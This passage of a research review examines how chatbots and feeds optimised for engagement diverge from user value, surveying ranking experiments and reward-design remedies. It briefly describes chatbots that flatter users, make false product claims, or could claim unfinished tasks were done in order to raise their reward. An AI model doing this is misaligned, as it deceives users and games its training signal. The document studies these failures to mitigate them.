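The 31% estimate has weaknesses. Participants were volunteers, and the pandemic had just begun. The survey led them step by step through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the feature would probably have had less effect without that guidance. The estimate also depends on treating people's earlier plans as the right standard, an assumption that critics of such models dispute.

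### The value people get from feeds and rankings

People can use a platform more than they want to and still benefit greatly from it overall. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks. Unwanted use of 48 minutes a day adds up to about 17 hours in that time, so each hour costs the user about 27 cents. The cost across the United States is about $20 billion a year. Estimates of consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay, range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for a single platform.

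Personalised ranking seems to add to that value. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who found that ranking items for each person produced much more consumer surplus than showing everyone the bestsellers first, though some people gained far more than others. This is good evidence that predicting behaviour can serve people, at least when they choose deliberately. But economists generally infer surplus from people's choices, or from how much money they would want to give something up. People may ask for a lot out of habit, so measuring surplus this way partly assumes that behaviour reflects preference, which is the point in dispute.

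Staying off Facebook for longer slightly improved how people said they felt. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The researchers paid a random 27% to leave the platform for six weeks and the rest to leave for one week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the six-week Facebook group scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the one-week group. The gain for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the study's many other outcomes.

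These effects are small. If the index followed a bell curve, a random person from the longer Facebook break would feel better than one from the shorter break 51.7% of the time. By comparison, the average psychological treatment has an effect of 0.27 standard deviations. Those who left for six weeks received $150 instead of $25, and the extra money may have improved their mood slightly.

The trial is weaker evidence about engagement-based ranking than its size suggests. App records show that most of the time people saved by using Facebook less, and all of the time they saved by using Instagram less, went to other phone apps. The trial therefore mainly compares one app with others, many of which also rank by engagement. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. The correlation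 between heavy ChatGPT use and loneliness in the trial by Fang and colleagues could likewise overstate or understate any effect of chatbot use on loneliness.

### Trials that changed the ranking

Experiments on ranking itself have mostly measured political attitudes, especially affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. In 2020, academics working with Meta randomly gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms, but after three months the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or other political attitudes.

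This null result is evidence against the idea that engagement ranking strongly polarises users. But it doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the normal ranking also filtered for quality. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% under the chronological feed. Removing the quality filters may have offset some of the benefit of removing the engagement ranking.

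*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on engagement or on these opinions.

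The second comparison included about three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see after going back to a chronological feed. A trial that switches a ranking off can therefore miss effects the ranking has already had. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed were a minority (24%) and may have been unusually easy or hard to influence. A change in political opinion is also not in itself a harm, and neither switch significantly affected polarisation or well-being.

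Two trials from the 2024 election modified the ranked feed instead of replacing it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) tested five rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Some rankings promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and sometimes also demoted toxic posts. Others added reliable news, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both parties.

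| Change | Length | Use of the platform | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram made chronological | 3 months | −20% and −10% of time | No detectable change |
| X's ranking switched on | 7 weeks | +0.14 SD | No detectable change |
| X's ranking switched off | 7 weeks | −0.06 SD (may be chance) | No detectable change |
| Hostile posts on X moved down | 1 week | Likes and shares did not fall | 2.1 points less on a 100-point scale |
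| Five new rankings, averaged | 6 months | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | 1.5 points less on a 100-point scale |

A 1.5-point fall in polarisation reverses about two and a half years of the average increase among Americans. The effect is tiny compared with the differences between people (0.027 standard deviations), and the evidence for it is moderate. The study had ten main outcomes, and if they were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual significance test by luck. The result is more believable because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction and the trial on X found a similar effect.

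More surprisingly, four of the five new rankings appeared to increase the time people spent on X. Any change should have reduced that time if X's ranking had already been the best possible at holding attention. The gain averaged only 19 seconds a day on desktop computers, but it suggests that a company can sometimes improve a feed without losing engagement.

Users reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of the ones that added news or challenged stereotypes. Their well-being did not change. Stray and colleagues suggest that the new posts may have been unpleasant to read or may have displaced ones that people valued. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without clearly worsening users' experience. What is good for a society can differ from what its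 members enjoy, so a reward based on only one would miss some of the other.

### Which results should carry over to chatbots?

The warning about short tests applies to chatbots too. Meta tested each version of its AI characters for seven days, but YouTube's watch time took up to three months to recover from a change that eventually increased it. A chatbot that flatters people or strings them along could look good for much longer than a week.

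Differences between engagement signals on social feeds probably apply to chatbots too. Sending a chatbot another message is more like replying to a post on X than liking it, since people also write back when they're annoyed. This fits Pang and colleagues' results with BlenderBot, where choosing replies that would keep users writing made the bot more controversial.

Asking users what they want is unlikely to remove sycophancy, because people favor their own side in what they endorse as well as in what they click. Twitter users said they wanted fewer attacks on their own side, but not fewer attacks on the other. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who discussed their quarrels gave higher ratings to replies that took their side.

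Effects on well-being may be just as hard to detect. A trial that doesn't use participants' earlier answers to reduce noise needs about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' trial of friendly chatbots had about 2,000 participants in total, so it could have missed an effect as large as most of those found for feeds.

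The 31% figure for unwanted use shouldn't be applied to chatbots. A feed supplies the next post automatically, but a chatbot usually waits for the user to write something, which gives people a chance to stop. Someone using a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet also has a natural stopping point. Companion apps have a less obvious one, and someone who sends forty messages after one in the morning may have much in common with the 13% who lost more than 100 minutes a day.

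The findings on political hostility depend on angry posts by other people, which a private conversation with a chatbot lacks. This difference also makes chatbots easier to study. When a feed changes its ranking for everyone, people who post learn what gets attention and change what they write. None of these trials could measure that effect, because they changed the feeds of only a few users. A chatbot's maker controls both the possible replies and the choice among them, so a randomised trial of a new version can capture most of the effects of a full release.

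## How can a reward model be made to track value, and how would one check?

Engineers can try to make a reward track value more closely by predicting something other than engagement, by collecting feedback later, or by giving engagement a smaller role. Each remedy relies on an assumption that may be false, so they also need a way to test the resulting reward.

### Asking some of the users

A platform can show a short survey to a random sample of users, train a model to predict the answers, and use the predictions to rank content for everyone. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a model for Facebook's short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), users answer the question "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale.

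Lakhani (2026), in *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement*, reports that Meta's older signals had a precision of 48.3%, while a model trained on survey answers reached 63.2%. Precision usually means the share of a model's picks that are right, so by that definition more than a third of the survey model's picks were still wrong. Meta also reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. But a model trained on survey answers should predict them better than watch time does, so the gain in precision doesn't show that the answers reflect value.

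Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot has 5,000 heavy users and 5,000 light users, and 80% of the heavy users and 40% of the light users are satisfied, so overall satisfaction is 60%. If 10% of the heavy users and 2% of the light users answer a survey, the company gets 600 answers, and 73% of them are favourable. Dividing each answer by its group's response rate, as inverse-propensity weighting does with clicks, brings the estimate back to 60%.

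*USM* (2024) makes this type of correction in a recommender by training a second model to predict who will submit a survey. In live tests, the share of survey answers reporting sexual content fell by 1.44%, and the share reporting inappropriate content by 3.53%.

The correction fails if satisfaction affects who answers. Suppose satisfied light users answer 3% of the time and dissatisfied ones 1.3%. Their overall response rate is still 2%, so the company can't detect the problem from the log, but the corrected estimate is 70% instead of 60%. To detect it, the company would need answers from people who ignored the survey, perhaps by paying a random few hundred of them to reply.

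Even if everyone responds, a survey measures only what its questions cover. The Twitter audit showed that ranking by stated preference can leave attacks on the other political side in place. A chatbot trained on predicted satisfaction could still learn to flatter.

### Anchoring behaviour to one trusted signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues infer value from logged behaviour without a survey. They assume that each Twitter notification either has value to the user (V = 1) or doesn't (V = 0), and that V is unobserved. They then pick one action they trust, called the anchor. They use the "See less often" button, assuming that users never press it on a notification they value.

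The anchor gives meaning to every other action. In their model, a simple relation follows from this assumption:

$$P(V=0 \mid X, c) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid X, c)}{P(A=1 \mid V=0, c)}$$

A = 1 means the user pressed the button, X is another action such as a reply, and c records whether the user saw, clicked or opened the notification. Suppose 2% of users who click on a notification and don't value it press the button. If 0.2% of users who click and then reply press it, a tenth of those users didn't value the notification. If 1% of users who click and leave press it, half of them didn't value the notification.

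The identifying assumption is that whether a user presses the button depends only on V and c. Angry replies may violate this assumption, because a user who enjoys an argument has little reason to ask for fewer posts like that one. Angry replies would then look like signs of value because few button presses accompany them. Milli and colleagues estimate that a notification that draws a reply has a 93% chance of being valued, which is hard to reconcile with later evidence that the posts people reply to on X hardly match their values.

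The results also depend on which links the model includes. An earlier version without the link between clicking and pressing the button gave clicked notifications only a 32% chance of being valued, below the model's starting point of 50%. People often click to find out what a notification is before they reject it. Adding the link raised the figure to 65%. The full model also learned that a long stay in the app is stronger evidence of value when the user opened the app from the notification (91%) than when they were already there (64%).

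The denominator is the weakest part of the fraction, because nobody observes how often users reject notifications they don't value. Milli and colleagues estimate the missing quantities by comparing notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm chose. They assume that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They warn that if the algorithm had learned to maximise clicks, the extra clicks would count as evidence of value. The estimates could therefore still reflect engagement, which they were meant to replace as a measure of value.

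They mainly checked whether the results looked sensible, for example whether a reply counted for more than a click. They also recommend comparing the estimates with surveys, asking users why they act as they do, and watching whether complaints rise once a platform optimises for the new measure.

### Rewarding what users do later

Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images, still rewards behaviour but looks beyond the next click. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, reward a recommendation for what the user does afterwards. Their main reward is

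$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i$$

where r_i is the value of the i-th later action, such as a save or a download, and γ reduces the credit for actions further away. If γ were 0.9, the fifth action would get 66% of the credit of the first.

To choose which actions to reward, the team studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and following one image to related ones predicted this increase. Once the team controlled for how much each person had seen, glancing at many topics predicted a lower chance of the increase, although the uncontrolled association was positive.

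A second reward penalises images that people open and abandon almost at once, and a third favours topics that are new to the user. The table shows their effects in live tests on the home feed, separately for Pinterest's core users and everyone else. A successful session is a visit with at least one action such as a save, a search or a click.

| Reward | Successful sessions, core / other users | Total time, core / other users |
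|---|---|---|
| Later saves and downloads | +0.24% / +0.48% | +0.09% / +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned images | +0.16% / +0.16% | +0.46% / +0.24% |
| New topics | +0.10% / +0.10% | +0.16% / +0.11% |

The penalty initially applied to any image abandoned within a second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were falling among non-core users, who need less time to decide whether an image interests them. Cutting their threshold to half a second fixed this.

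These rewards should help against clickbait, which earns only a click. But retention is still a form of engagement, as is every other outcome in these tests except a fall in hides and reports. People also return out of habit to apps they wish they used less. Pinterest calls a chain of related images a "rabbit hole", and a longer one may mean that the user is inspired or that they can't stop, but Wang and colleagues didn't ask users which it was.

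### Forecasting a long-term outcome

A company could aim for a better long-term outcome than retention, such as well-being after six months, but it can't wait six months for every A/B test. The surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed for social programmes, offers a shortcut. Researchers first use old data to predict the long-term outcome Y from short-term outcomes S and background facts X. They then apply the prediction to both groups in a new experiment:

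$$\text{estimated effect} = E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{new version}] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{old version}]$$

Here μ(S, X) is the average of Y in the old data among people with the same S and X. Suppose in the old data each extra task a user finishes per week is associated with 0.5 points more well-being, and each extra retry with 0.2 points less. A new chatbot that adds 0.4 tasks and removes 0.5 retries per week then has an estimated effect on well-being of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 points.

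Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. They hid the long-term results in Riverside and predicted them using data from three other places, where they hid who had received training. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they got an estimate close to the true effect over nine years. For employment, the standard error was also 35% smaller than that of an estimate made from the real long-term outcome.

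The key assumption is surrogacy, which means that among people with the same background and short-term outcomes, knowing who got the new version must not help predict the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement. Clicks predict purchases in data from informative advertisements, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Using time spent on the seller's website as a predictor alongside clicks would reduce the error. The two datasets can't be used to test surrogacy, because neither contains both who got the new version and the long-term outcome.

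The link between short-term and long-term outcomes must also be the same in the old data and the new experiment. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) points out that this assumption fails if the intervention changes the link. Hidden causes are another problem. Someone with a lot of free time may both chat more and keep a subscription longer, so the old data would overstate how much extra chatting prolongs subscriptions. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden causes can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the index meant to handle hidden causes.

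A surrogate index is safer to use for judging a few new versions than as a reward. Training against it favours any reply that raises the short-term outcomes, including in ways absent from the old data. The chatbot in the example could raise its score by telling users that unfinished tasks were done. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have matched real long-term results in several studies, but this would help only with interventions like those studied.

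### Asking after the consequences are known

Developers can also collect feedback after users know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a simulated shopping assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and ask about three televisions. The chatbot can see every feature, but the customer can't. A language model plays the customer and judges the conversation. In ordinary training it does this as soon as the conversation ends, while in hindsight training it first learns whether the product it chose has the feature it needed.

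Hindsight training works because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. A false claim about a television's resolution can raise a customer's hopes, but it doesn't change the television, so lying no longer earns the chatbot a higher reward. The simulator's mistakes are less dangerous for the same reason. Hindsight training still helped when the team replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model.

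Liang and colleagues scored each customer's choice from −1 to 1. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have met the requirement. A Llama 2 chatbot trained with reinforcement learning on immediate feedback earned nearly perfect ratings, but its customers averaged −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback instead produced lower ratings but a customer average of +0.18.

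In a later experiment, 200 people each shopped with one of two Llama 3 chatbots. They rated the chatbot twice, before and after finding out what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

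Customers of the first chatbot would have done better on average by buying nothing, yet the chatbots would have scored equally well in an A/B test based on the first rating.

This method works unusually well when a user is shopping for a product with a listed feature, because the outcome is simple and the simulator can look it up. If the user wanted advice about a quarrel with a friend, the simulator would have to predict whether the friend will forgive them, and its guess would become the standard for good advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulation. A company can instead ask real users a week later, which should work for advice about a refund or a repair. Asking later won't correct a false belief that the user never discovers, though, and the Claude users kept approving of replies that encouraged their false beliefs.

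### Giving engagement a smaller role

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, left users' live reactions out of the reward for a search assistant on the Chinese platform RedNote. They used fixed rules and AI judges, calibrated against experts, to score each answer. Some scores cover basic requirements, such as factual accuracy and format. Others cover usefulness, such as putting the answer first. The reward multiplies the two parts:

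$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m} \times \frac{\sum_j w_j u_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The s_i are the m basic scores, the u_j are the usefulness scores with weights w_j, and δ is 0.01. The first part acts as a gate. An answer that passes two basic checks, fails a third completely, and scores 0.9 for usefulness gets a reward of only 0.19, compared with 0.5 for one that passes all three and scores 0.5 for usefulness. If the system averaged the two parts instead, the flawed answer would score higher, at 0.78 against 0.75.

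The gate weakens as engineers add checks because the formula averages over them. With one failure among nine checks, the flawed answer's reward rises to 0.54, and that answer again scores highest. A non-negotiable requirement therefore needs its own gate.

Compared with a weighted sum of the same scores, the gated reward raised the score for avoiding made-up claims from 0.971 to 0.984 and the score for using evidence well from 0.586 to 0.709. These scores came from the reward system itself, but experts also preferred the gated version's answers in a blind comparison. Wu and colleagues then used engagement to check the result in a live test against the model before reinforcement learning. A measure of how often people read the answers rose by 1.03%, and repeat searches fell by 2.81%.

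Engagement is more informative in this role because nobody trained the assistant to raise it. It can still mislead, since a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to search again.

A company can also set a floor on engagement, choosing the version with the highest estimated value among those that lose no more than, say, 1% of use. This protects the business, but it would block a change that helped people cut unwanted use.

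A release check such as Meta's 65% ceiling on win rates is meant to catch overoptimisation and would not detect proxy divergence. Giving engagement a small weight in the reward isn't a reliable safeguard either, because the effect also depends on how easily the chatbot can raise the engagement score, as the goodbyes from Meta's assistant showed.

### Testing a proxy

A proxy isn't justified just because users who score higher on it are also better off, though companies often defend proxies this way. In an invented example, a chatbot company counts messages and asks users a week later to rate, from 0 to 100, how worthwhile their time with the chatbot was. It divides its users into three equal groups.

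| Users (invented figures) | Messages per week | Value rating |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 55 |
| Medium | 30 | 62 |
| Heavy | 80 | 70 |

Users who send more messages get more value, at about 0.2 points per message. The company then looks at five past A/B tests.

| Product change (invented figures) | Messages | Value rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gives instructions one step at a time | +8% | −1.5 |
| Ends every reply with a question | +5% | −0.4 |
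| Flatters the user | +2% | −0.9 |
| Finds files faster | −3% | +0.5 |
| Answers fully the first time | −6% | +0.8 |

Across these changes, the correlation between messages and value is −0.93. The average user sends 40 messages a week, so the first change adds 3.2. Based on the pattern among users, value should have risen by about 0.6 points, but in the test it fell by 1.5. Both tables can be true because the number of messages varies for a different reason in each. People who find the chatbot useful send more messages, but these product changes altered how many messages each task took. Training a chatbot changes the product, so the second table is the relevant one.

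To build that table, the company needs to measure value directly in a random sample of users from both groups in each test. The measure should suit the product, such as whether users later regret taking advice or whether a refund arrived. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 1.5-point difference with 80% power takes about 4,400 answers per group. Detecting a 0.4-point difference takes about 61,000, so the company will learn more from many tests together than from any one test of a small change. Five tests are too few, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.93 runs from about −0.3 to almost −1.

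Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, compared short-term proxies with a long-term metric across 307 A/B tests of a recommender. They warn that measuring both on the same users inflates the correlation. If one group has more enthusiasts by chance, it will send more messages and give higher ratings, whatever the product change did. In their simulated example, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but the observed correlation is 0.53 because the chance errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects.

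One remedy is a statistical model that estimates and removes the chance errors shared by the proxy and value measurements. A simpler one is to measure the proxy on a random half of the users and value on the other half. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026), which compared 69 candidate proxies across 262 experiments, argues that the shared errors can help rank the candidates. But the best-ranked proxy may still be a poor one.

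A proxy also has to respond clearly enough for a test to detect a change. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine this with alignment in one measure:

$$\text{proxy quality} = \frac{\text{correlation of true effects}}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\text{variance of chance error}}{\text{variance of the proxy's true effects}}}}$$

A proxy with a correlation of 0.8 and eight times as much error variance as true variance has a quality of 0.27. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 and half as much error variance as true variance has a quality of 0.41, so it is the better choice. With a hundred times as many users, the first proxy's quality rises to 0.77 and the second's to 0.50, so the first becomes the better choice. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) also found that more responsive proxies tend to track the long-term goal less well.

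Past tests can't establish how a proxy will behave as a reward. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that future product changes will resemble past ones, but training a chatbot to raise the proxy will probably break that assumption. Han and colleagues' check on their heart model had the same limit. The company should therefore train several versions, each with a different weight on the proxy, test each on users, and measure value again.

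| Predicted metric | Actual metric | Value | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The proxy works at this weight |
| Rises | Does not rise | Any result | Overoptimisation |
| Rises | Rises | Does not rise | Proxy divergence |

The company should also check value separately for groups that might be vulnerable and keep the measure of value out of training. If the company trains the chatbot on the week-later survey, it will need a different final check, such as whether a sample of users had their problems solved.
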